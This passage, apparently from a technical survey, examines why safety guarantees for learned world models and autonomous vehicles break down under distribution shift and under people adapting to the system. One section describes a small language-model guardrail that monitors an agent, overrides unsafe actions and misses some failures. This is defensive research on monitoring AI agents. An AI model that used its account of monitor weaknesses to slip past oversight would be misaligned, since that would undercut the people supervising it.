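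The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven numbers in its state. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot stayed safe but failed at hopping. It earned 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this result to the backup controller and the size of the invariant set, and they regard finding large enough sets for complex systems as an open problem. Hopper's state is small compared with even a 64-by-64 colour image, which contains 12,288 numbers, over a thousand times as many.

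### Guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents read text, and the possible texts are no easier to list than the possible images. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a guardrail that can take over from such an agent instead of only refusing to continue. The guardrail is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It estimates how close the agent would come to failure if it took the proposed action and then did everything possible to stay safe. When the estimate indicates failure, the guardrail substitutes its own action. It learns by trial and error in a driving simulator that directly measures whether the car has crashed.

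In the driving test, the model gets a text description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chooses how to steer. The table shows how often each model reached the goal when it did all the steering.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| The guardrail that reads the text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
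| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two OpenAI models are well behind current ones, but the guardrail still came impressively close to the version with perfect information for such a small model. It was less reliable as a monitor, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. Three Llama models without the safety training succeeded for four or five, but eight carts are too few to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

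Pandya and colleagues also tested whether the guardrail could protect a car by advising a driver simulated by another language model. They told the guardrail the right way to steer, so it only had to decide when to step in and how to phrase the advice. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a simulated driver who listens only to advice that sounds urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

None of these measured success rates comes with a guarantee. The underlying theory defines the largest set of situations from which an agent can stay safe, but the trained network only approximates that set, and no theorem limits its error. The method also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, in effect a good world model, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open challenge in many areas where agents work.

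### Accurate predictions and unsafe decisions

The October 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models* collects evidence that making a network as accurate as possible is not a reliable route to safety when nobody can prove that it is accurate enough. One finding it reviews is that how well a model predicts the next step need not correlate with how well an agent performs when it plans with that model.

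Accuracy scores are averages, but safety often depends on a few predictions that decide between actions. Suppose one model of the crossing predicts the trees and clouds very well but places an approaching car two metres too far back, while another blurs the background but places the car correctly. The robot is safer with the second model, even though the first may well have the better score. "Decision-critical error" is the survey's term for an error that changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan counts as safest.

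Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong for the plans a planner selects, even when they are right on average. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "predictive safety illusion" when a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

*Towards Safe World Models* therefore separates evidence about predictions from evidence about plans, actual behaviour and long-term operation. The OccWorld model, for example, predicts which parts of a street will be occupied. Its developers tested its predictions and the routes planned with it, but those tests don't show that a car using it would drive safely.

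### States that nobody listed

Engineers can read a finite model's list of states and look for what is missing. A neural network's latent state is a list of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can share one latent state. The shield must then treat them alike, so it either blocks the safe one or permits the unsafe one. A finite model that leaves out fog has the same defect, but engineers can add fog once they think of it. With a network, they would first have to find out whether the latent state already represents it.

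A world model can be wrong about new situations even if its latent state is good. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery agent that trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the agent has never seen the forklifts that drive there. Methods for estimating a learned model's error exist, but Delgrange notes that they are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. Neither assumption holds for an agent that has just found a shortcut.

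### Learned labels for "unsafe"

In a finite shield, the set of bad states is specified exactly. When the model works with images, a network has to learn from examples which latent states are bad, and its mistakes lead directly to errors in the risk estimate.

How much the network's errors matter depends on whether they are scattered or systematic. If the network misses a random 5% of collisions, a true risk of 1% is estimated as 0.95%, a harmless error. If it misses every collision with a wheelchair user because the training data contained none, the estimated risk of such collisions is zero, however well the world model predicts movement.

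*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three ways to use the labels: adding a classifier to a finished world model, training the world model itself on the labels, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. A classifier added at the end can't recover information the world model has already discarded. The other two designs can preserve more of the relevant information, but only about labelled hazards. A simulator can supply labels for collisions and budgets, as it did for the driving and shopping guardrails. A specification that covers harm of any kind would need labels for harms that people have never seen or would disagree about.

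### Confidence sets for a network

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could give PAC guarantees for finite models because they had a count for every state and action, which let them calculate confidence intervals. A neural network's output doesn't come with such an interval. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. Engineers treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty, so an ensemble is a rough version of weighing many theories.

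In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed low everywhere, including on the patch, and the shield that relied on it let the car crash. In the terms of the previous section, the true theory was missing and the remaining theories made similar predictions.

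Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later, and make the shield more cautious when the error grows. In the same situation, their shield steered the car away in time. The guarantee they prove limits how often the prediction error exceeds the shield's margin, not how often the car crashes.

Conformal prediction is a more general way to get valid confidence sets, and it works for any network, however inaccurate. Engineers record $N$ new runs that played no part in training and note the model's worst error in each. They then sort these errors and take the one at position

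$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 999 runs and $\alpha = 1\%$, that is the 990th smallest. If the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its worst error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds this value with probability at most 1%.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a vehicle that parks itself using images. It takes a finished neural world model, trains one extra network to read off how the vehicle will move and another to mark unsafe areas in the image, and uses conformal prediction to surround each planned path with a tube of possible positions. The shield accepts a path only if the whole tube avoids the marked areas and the vehicle can still stop safely. There were no violations in 288 trials. For parking a tractor with a trailer, the shield raised the share of successful trials from 60.4% to 82.3%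 and reduced the share of unsafe ones from 34.4% to zero.

This is the strongest result so far for a shield on an image-based world model. On its own, a record of 288 clean trials shows with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. The formal guarantee might add to that, but it has gaps where a general agent would need it most:

- It covers one path drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, while the planner compares many paths and keeps the one that looks best. Kim and colleagues state that applying the guarantee to the selected path takes an additional assumption.
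- The tube accounts for errors in predicting the vehicle's motion, but not for an obstacle that the other network fails to mark.
- The obstacles must stand still.

### Data needs that grow with the number of states

For finite models, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the model error in a state is at most $\eta$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the agent has tried every relevant action there at least

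$$m \ge \frac{|S|^2}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a million states, two actions and an error of 0.003, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ trials of each action in each state. The formula is loose, but even a much better one would require some data for every state, and there are about $10^{29{,}592}$ possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

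A neural network avoids this problem by learning from some crossings how cars behave at others, which is why it can handle images. But engineers lose the proof that it generalizes correctly, because the theorems for finite models get their certainty from separate counts for each state.

Conformal prediction restores some certainty regardless of the number of states, but its guarantee holds only on average over all runs, so it can hide a high risk in fog, just as pooled collision data can. It also needs more data as the limit $\alpha$ gets smaller. With fewer than $1/\alpha - 1$ recorded runs, the position $k$ lies beyond the end of the list, so the tube becomes infinitely wide and the shield blocks everything. A limit of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 recorded runs, however good the network is, and they must all come from the same unchanged environment as the run the shield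 is meant to protect.

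## What changes when people or other learning agents respond to the system?

Suppose an automated car has to merge into busy traffic. In 10,000 recorded merges, the other driver yielded 98% of the time. When a driver doesn't yield, the car brakes, and a collision follows in 5% of cases. The risk per merge is therefore $0.02 \times 0.05$, or 0.1%. The 95% interval for the yielding rate is about ±0.3 percentage points. Even at the lower end of that interval, the risk is 0.11%, so a shield with a limit of 0.2% permits the merge.

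Over the following months, drivers learn that the car always backs down if they hold their ground. Yielding falls to 80% and the collision risk per merge rises to 0.01, so the chance of a collision in twenty merges goes from 2% to 18%. The new yielding rate is far outside the old interval. Even a million merges recorded before the change would only have narrowed that interval to about ±0.0003 around a rate that no longer holds. Pooling new data with the old corrects the estimate slowly. After 1,000 new merges, the pooled estimate of yielding is 96.4%, which puts the risk at 0.0018, less than a fifth of the true figure.

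The engineers collected their data correctly, but drivers changed their behavior in response to the car, which behaves as it does partly because its shield makes it brake. This is a policy-induced shift, a change in the environment caused by deploying the system.

### Why there is no fixed probability to learn

At a merge, the next state depends on what the car does and on what the other driver does. If $b$ stands for the driver's behaviour and $\pi$ for the car's policy, then

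$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma_\pi(b \mid s,a)\; T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The factor $T$ describes the physics of two vehicles and stays the same. $\sigma_\pi$ is the probability that a driver does $b$, which depends on what drivers have come to expect from a car with policy $\pi$. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines an MDP of this kind, in which the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy.

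The risk of running policy $\pi$ among people who are used to policy $\pi'$ is $R(\pi, \pi')$. Old data can at best reveal $R(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{old}})$, but after people adjust, the risk is $R(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$. In the example, these are 0.001 and 0.01. A robust shield's intervals allow for sampling error in the first risk, but not for the difference between the two. Brorholt and colleagues also assume a fixed environment. This assumption is so standard that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the environment a single true transition kernel in its formal framework, even though it describes physical systems as constantly changing.

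In principle, engineers could restore a fixed MDP by adding drivers' expectations to the state. But sensors can't detect expectations, and all 10,000 merges took place while drivers still found the car unfamiliar, so they provide no data on how drivers change once they know it. A whole town provides roughly one observation of that change. If engineers tried the car in ten similar towns and yielding never collapsed, they could be 95% confident only that it would collapse in fewer than 26% of such towns.

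How serious the problem is depends on how the other party responds:

| The other party | Example at the merge | Can a fixed model cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Varies but doesn't react | Some drivers are more patient than others | Yes, the probabilities can cover the differences |
| Reacts to each action | A driver slows down when the car signals | Yes, if the model includes the signal and the data cover it |
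| Learns over time | Drivers discover that the car backs down | Only until they change their behaviour |
| Looks for weaknesses | Someone works out which manoeuvre confuses the car and repeats it | No, past frequencies are no guide |

An adversary can make a rare event common. If a certain manoeuvre defeats the car's sensors and ordinary drivers make it once in a million merges, someone who knows about it can make it every time, so engineers need a worst-case analysis.

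### How drivers treat automated vehicles

The fall from 98% to 80% is invented, but researchers have measured whether people behave differently around automated vehicles. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short traffic recordings from Waymo's automated cars for drivers who cut in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. The difference was almost as large when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

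A world model fitted to traffic among human drivers would therefore misjudge how people cut in front of the Waymo car. It is less clear whether the car is in more danger. Gaps under 10 metres were more common in front of it (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 metres were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). The vehicle cutting in was also typically faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was probably widening in most cases. In the merging example, drivers may yield less often, but a smaller share of their failures to yield may end in a collision.

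These recordings can't show that drivers learned anything, because they compare two kinds of vehicle and don't follow the same drivers over time. Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that the Waymo car leaves more room ahead, which may create the openings.

Experiments suggest that drivers' beliefs about automated vehicles strongly affect how they respond to them. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reviews two studies in which drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of approaching automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, after researchers had told them how the automated vehicles would behave. Studies that gave no such information found no significant difference. Neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking, although its participants knew which oncoming vehicles were automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in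 which drivers responded differently to automated vehicles only when they could recognise them.

If drivers respond based on their beliefs about the car, yielding could drop sharply after a news report or a popular video, before most drivers have encountered the car. Nothing in the fleet's records would indicate the drop beforehand. People may also differ widely from the average, since *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit automated vehicles.

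People also adapt to automation in their own cars. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes a lane-keeping system that guided drivers through forces on the steering wheel. Drivers began to speed, which cancelled the safety benefit measured at a fixed speed. When the system gave less support above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. Designers can therefore partly shape how people respond to a system. For example, a merging car that sometimes holds its place when it is safe might keep more drivers yielding than one that always backs down.

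### When retraining settles down

The obvious remedy for outdated data is to collect new data and retrain the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

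Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L(\theta', \theta)$ be the average loss of model $\theta'$ on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Each round of retraining replaces the current model $\theta_t$ with the model $\theta'$ that minimizes $L(\theta', \theta_t)$, so the new model is the best one for the data that the old model produced.

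A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

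Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining goes back and forth forever. A driving version would be a car that pushes in whenever its model predicts that drivers will probably yield, which annoys drivers so that they stop yielding. When the model predicts that they won't yield, the car hangs back and they wave it in. Every model is wrong as soon as the engineers deploy it, and retraining then produces a model that predicts the opposite.

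This kind of jump is a particular concern with shields. A shield with a limit of 0.2% permits a merge at an estimated risk of 0.19% and blocks it at 0.21%, so a tiny change in the model can determine whether the car merges. Other drivers would respond to the difference, and $\varepsilon$ could then be very large.

Mandal and colleagues extend the theory to MDPs. They prove that retraining settles if the environment responds weakly enough and the agent's objective includes a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The condition is very strict. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty weight of 1 and rewards that don't respond to the agent, the sensitivity of the transition probabilities must be below about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. A heavier penalty allows a stronger response but moves the agent further from the reward it is supposed to earn. Retraining might still settle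 on a real street, since the condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but this result can't guarantee it.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop the assumption about how people respond. They prove that choosing at random among the successive models of a low-regret learning algorithm is approximately stable however people respond, even if their behaviour changes abruptly. Low regret means that the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the back-and-forth example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest moves the predictions towards one half, and the oscillation dies out.

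The result is impressive, but stability is a weak property to base a safety case on. It means that no other single model would have had a lower average loss on the same data, but that loss can still be high. Suppose the merging car's engineers retrain the model after yielding has fallen to 80%, and drivers don't change any further. The model is now stable and accurate, but it puts the risk at ten times the old level, so the shield blocks every merge. Retraining has corrected the certificate, but only after it was wrong for months.

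### How fast people can change

$\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends only on the current model, so the same model must always produce the same data, even though real drivers remember what happened before. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) instead lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the deployed policy. One of its algorithms deploys the same policy several times before retraining, which gives the environment time to respond.

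Engineers who can't wait for drivers' behavior to settle need a limit on how fast that behavior can change. Suppose the share of drivers who yield can fall by at most one percentage point a week, the car records 1,000 merges a week, and engineers update the shield weekly. An average over the last $w$ weeks may then be $w/2$ points above the current share, and the share may fall by another point before the next update.

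With ten weeks of data, the sampling error is 0.3 points, but the allowance for change is 6 points. With one week of data, they are 0.9 and 1.5 points, and the total of 2.4 points is close to the best possible. If the observed yielding rate is 98%, the shield must therefore allow for a rate as low as 95.6%. That puts the risk at 0.0022, so the shield blocks the merge even if drivers haven't changed. Collecting data for longer increases the total error, and the only way to reduce both errors is to record more merges each week. The guarantee fails if the yielding rate ever falls by ten points in a week.

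### Safety margins when others respond

Several recent methods adapt conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin based on the errors in recorded runs, to settings where others respond to the system. These methods have to deal with a circular problem, because a car's margin affects how it moves, its movement affects how people move, and their movement determines what margin the car needs.

A shield's guarantee can fail even if people never learn. An MDP can model someone who reacts to each action in a fixed way, because its transition probabilities already depend on the action. But a conformal margin is calculated from whole recorded paths, in which people were reacting to a different policy, so it may not hold under the new one.

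Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tested this with simulated vehicles that avoid one another. They compared a margin set once from 1,000 runs with margins recalculated over four rounds of 250 runs each. In one version, they also retrained the predictor in each round. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| How they set the margin | Two vehicles: predictions missed (target 15%) | Two vehicles: successful runs | Three vehicles: predictions missed (target 10%) | Three vehicles: successful runs |
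|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| In rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| In rounds, with a retrained predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The one-time margin was far too cautious with two vehicles and sometimes left them stuck. With three vehicles, it missed 40.4% of predictions, four times as many as it should have. The same kind of shift can therefore make a guarantee either too cautious or too weak. Missed predictions don't necessarily lead to collisions, though, which occurred in only 2.3% of the three-vehicle runs.

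Binny and Dixit prove that the margins converge if a change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next calculated margin. Their guarantee applies only once the margins have settled, so it doesn't cover earlier rounds.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the system safe in every round of policy updates. Simple recalibration is not enough to achieve this. Suppose pedestrians step further aside the closer a car passes, so that a car using a margin of $r$ metres needs one of $3 - 0.5r$ metres. Engineers start cautiously at 4 metres and find that 1 metre would have been enough. If they switch to 1 metre, the car passes much closer, pedestrians move more, and the car needs 2.5 metres.

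The remedy is to allow in advance for the effect of the change. Let $q$ be the margin that the latest data call for, and let $\kappa$ be a limit on how much the required margin can change for each metre of change in the margin used. The new margin must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|, \qquad\text{so for } q \le r_{\text{old}}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

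is the smallest safe choice. In the example, $q = 1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $r_{\text{old}} = 4$, which gives 2 metres. At 2 metres, the car needs exactly 2 metres.

In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 runs in each round and wanted 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay inside the predicted region. The share fell to nearly zero with a margin set only once. It also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds with simple recalibration, but then recovered. With the correction, the share stayed at the target throughout while the margin shrank. The simulated pedestrian leaves the region by moving away from the car, so the drops show that the statistical guarantee failed, which is less alarming than a loss of safety.

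In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions. The other five quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions anyway and hardly responded to changes in the margin. How much the correction matters therefore depends on how the other agents behave.

Confidence in the guarantee also falls over repeated rounds, because the data in each round have a 5% chance of being misleading. Over twenty rounds, these chances can add up to 100%, so a guarantee that covers every round needs a stricter standard in each one and more data to meet it.

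*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for decisions such as lending. A bank begins with a threshold so strict that nobody gets a loan, then relaxes it in steps. Before each step, it adds up the loss it would have had at the new threshold on the latest data, an allowance for sampling error, and $\tau$ times the size of the step. It takes the step only if the total is within the risk limit. $\tau$ must be larger than the applicants' true sensitivity to changes in the threshold. That sensitivity is usually unknown, and the paper suggests estimating it from knowledge of the field.

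Choosing a larger $\tau$ to be cautious slows the process. Suppose thresholds run from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is 1, the sampling allowance is half a percentage point, and the bank wants to finish within two percentage points of its risk limit. The procedure may take up to 200 rounds, and by Hoeffding's inequality each round needs about 180,000 fresh observations. With $\tau = 10$, it may take 2,000 rounds.

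Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid waiting for new data by assuming that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, explains how the environment shifts. They use a generative model to produce synthetic data for the current value of that quantity, then calculate the margin from those data. This works for rush hour, when traffic density explains the shift, but a shift can also depend on what drivers believe about a car, which no sensor measures.

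All these methods replace the assumption that people don't change with a different one, and they promise different things in return:

| Method | What it assumes about people | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | They don't change | A limit on risk, with stated confidence |
| Recent data with an allowance | They change no faster than a known rate | A limit on risk until the next update |
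| Binny and Dixit | They respond weakly enough for the margins to converge | The target miss rate, once the margins have settled |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Their response to a change of plan has a known limit, and a safe starting margin exists | The target safety rate in each round |
| Li and colleagues | Their response to a change of threshold has a known limit, and a safe starting threshold exists | Risk within the limit in every round |
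| Rahaman and Deshmukh | Something observable explains how they change | Valid margins for the changes it explains |
| Farina and Perdomo | Nothing | Stability, with no limit on the loss |

Methods that are meant to guarantee safety in every round need a limit on how people would respond to a policy that nobody has deployed yet. Past policy changes provide some evidence, especially if they were small and gradual. Engineers can also reason from people's motives. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes smooth responses, whereas the other models it surveys start from what people want.

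A driver who refuses to yield to the merging car saves a few seconds but risks a collision. Once the driver is sure that the car will stop, the risk seems to vanish. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2018 game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, who argued that when a vehicle always yields, the best choice for everyone around it is to take the gap. Engineers could have predicted from this argument, without any data, that drivers would yield less. They could also have predicted that the drop might be sudden, which a limit on the response rules out.

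### When the other party is also a machine

Habit makes people slow to change how they drive, but a software update can overnight change the behavior of thousands of automated cars. There would then be no basis for assuming that behavior shifts by at most one percentage point a week.

Learning systems can also change one another's data. Farina and Perdomo give the example of navigation apps, where each app's recommendations affect the travel times the others learn from. They prove that if every system uses a low-regret algorithm, the systems' joint behaviour over time is approximately stable, meaning that none could have lowered its own average loss by using one fixed model throughout. Again, this result does not limit accidents. Stable policies may also fall short of the best available. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this limitation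 of the policies found in earlier work on performative reinforcement learning, including work on competing agents.

It is also hard to tell when such systems have settled. In the three-vehicle simulation, where every vehicle used conformal margins, the margins met the stopping rule after four rounds when the predictor was not retrained. But they began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the process, so an engineer who stopped after the fourth round would have certified a system that had not settled.

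When the other agents are software rather than people, a certificate could list the versions for which it holds and expire when one of them changes. That would require companies to share their release schedules, and it would not help with systems that keep learning between releases.

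## Can safety be required against everything people might do?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI system. To avoid having to predict how people will respond to a new policy, they suggest listing the ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check that the system is safe for each one.

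For the merging car, the list would include "yields" and "doesn't yield". The car may then merge only if it can avoid a collision in both cases, so safety doesn't depend on whether 98% of drivers yield or 80%. The guarantee still holds if drivers learn that the car backs down and stop yielding. A change in behaviour can break the guarantee only if people start doing something that isn't on the list.

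### How to compute a shield from a game

Checking every item on the list amounts to solving a safety game, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, but with a person as the opponent. Suppose a hospital robot drives down a narrow corridor towards a person. We measure the gap between them in half-metre cells, and the robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the robot keeps its speed or changes it by 1, then moves at the resulting speed. The person sees what the robot does and either stands still or walks one cell towards the robot. The robot loses if the gap closes during a step in which the robot moved.

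The algorithm, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes it, works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states as dangerous, then adds every state where the opponent can answer each of the robot's actions with a move into a marked state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is a } b \text{ with } f(s,a,b) \in D_k \,\}.$$

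Here $D_0$ is the set of unsafe states, $a$ is the robot's action, $b$ is the person's, and $f(s,a,b)$ is the state that follows.

| Robot's speed | Gaps added in round 1 | Gaps added in round 2 | Safe gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 cells | 4 and 5 cells | 6 cells or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 cells | None | 3 cells or more |
| 1 | None | None | 1 cell or more |

At speed 2, the robot can at best slow to 1. It then moves one cell, and the person may also move one, which closes a gap of two cells. At speed 3 with a gap of five cells, the robot avoids a collision in the next step but may then be at speed 2 with a gap of two, which the algorithm has already marked as unsafe. A third round marks no new states, so the remaining states are safe. At speed 2 with a gap of six cells, for example, the shield lets the robot keep its speed but not accelerate.

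The proof holds even if the person remembers every earlier meeting with the robot, bears a grudge or plans ahead, because the robot has a safe response to each move. The model therefore doesn't need a state for what people have come to expect. In a grid world with an adversary, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* found that a zero-risk shield of this kind also helped the agent learn its task, since the agent didn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

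The safe gap and the proof both depend on the list of what people might do, though. If the list also includes running two cells per step, the safe gap at speed 3 rises from six cells to eight. If somebody on a scooter covers four cells in a step and the list doesn't include that, the proof no longer applies. Engineers could estimate how often people do something unlisted and add that to the risk, but they would again depend on a frequency that may change once people get used to the robot.

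### Safe following distances

The best-known success of this approach is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to avoid relying on test mileage to show that a car is safe. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume that society would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. By their estimate, showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because even if it were accurate for one driving policy, a new policy could confuse other drivers in a way that nobody had modelled.

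Their simplest rule is that a car must not hit the one in front. The list for the car in front includes any braking up to a fixed limit. The worst case is that it suddenly brakes at that limit while the car behind is still accelerating and takes a moment to react. The smallest safe distance is then

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, $b_r$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_f$ is the most the front car may brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

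Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 1 second, and the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The distance is $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres, or nearly three seconds of driving. It changes a good deal with the assumed limits:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
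| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| The reaction time is half a second | 40.4 m |
| The reaction time is two seconds | 91.0 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the engineers have allowed for only 8, a rear car that just meets its own limits hits it at about 23 km/h. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the impact speed is about 51 km/h. Allowing for instant stops would prevent both crashes, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under such a rule and want regulators to settle on reasonable limits.

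The proof is short. The rear car must brake as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room for that. The car doesn't have to search through possible futures. On a road where all lanes have the same shape, it can also work out a separate constraint for each neighbouring car and obey the strictest, so the calculation stays manageable as traffic gets denser. At junctions, constraints from different routes can conflict, so the method needs extra right-of-way rules.

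Later work supports the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. It also translated the formal model into code for engineers to run in simulation, with monitors that measure how closely the simulated cars match the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites studies that calibrate the rules on recordings of ordinary driving, apply them to the US road-safety agency's pre-crash scenarios and extend them to uncertain perception. Much of this later work is about whether the limits and the car's sensors match real traffic, which a theorem prover cannot determine.

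### When no move is safe

If the hospital robot's engineers assume no limit on how fast a person can move, every step forward might end in a collision, so the shield only allows the robot to stand still. Realistic limits have much the same effect in a crowd. Suppose people walk at up to 1.5 m/s and the robot plans two seconds ahead. Each person could then be anywhere within three metres, an area of 28 square metres. If there is one person per ten square metres, scattered at random, a given spot has about a 6% chance of being out of everybody's reach. With one person per square metre, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

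A robot halts, or moves back and forth indefinitely, when its predictions of where people might go block every path. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, after work by Trautman and Krause in 2010.

Better prediction doesn't fully solve the freezing problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk, because it may see no way through unless it expects people to make room for it. *Frozone* (2020) describes a way to steer robots around places where they are likely to freeze. The method doesn't assume that people cooperate, but it is meant for crowds of at most one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid completely without people's help.

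Cars have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway with other cars on all sides. It can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. This situation eventually arises on any highway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked.

People can also deliberately make a robot freeze. Pedestrians who learn that it always gives way can keep it from going anywhere, though they can't make it unsafe if its list of what people might do is complete.

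### Settling for not being at fault

When no safe action exists, no shield exists either. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes lowering the safety requirements as the practical solution. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this by guaranteeing only that the car will never be part of the cause of an accident, rather than that it will never be in one.

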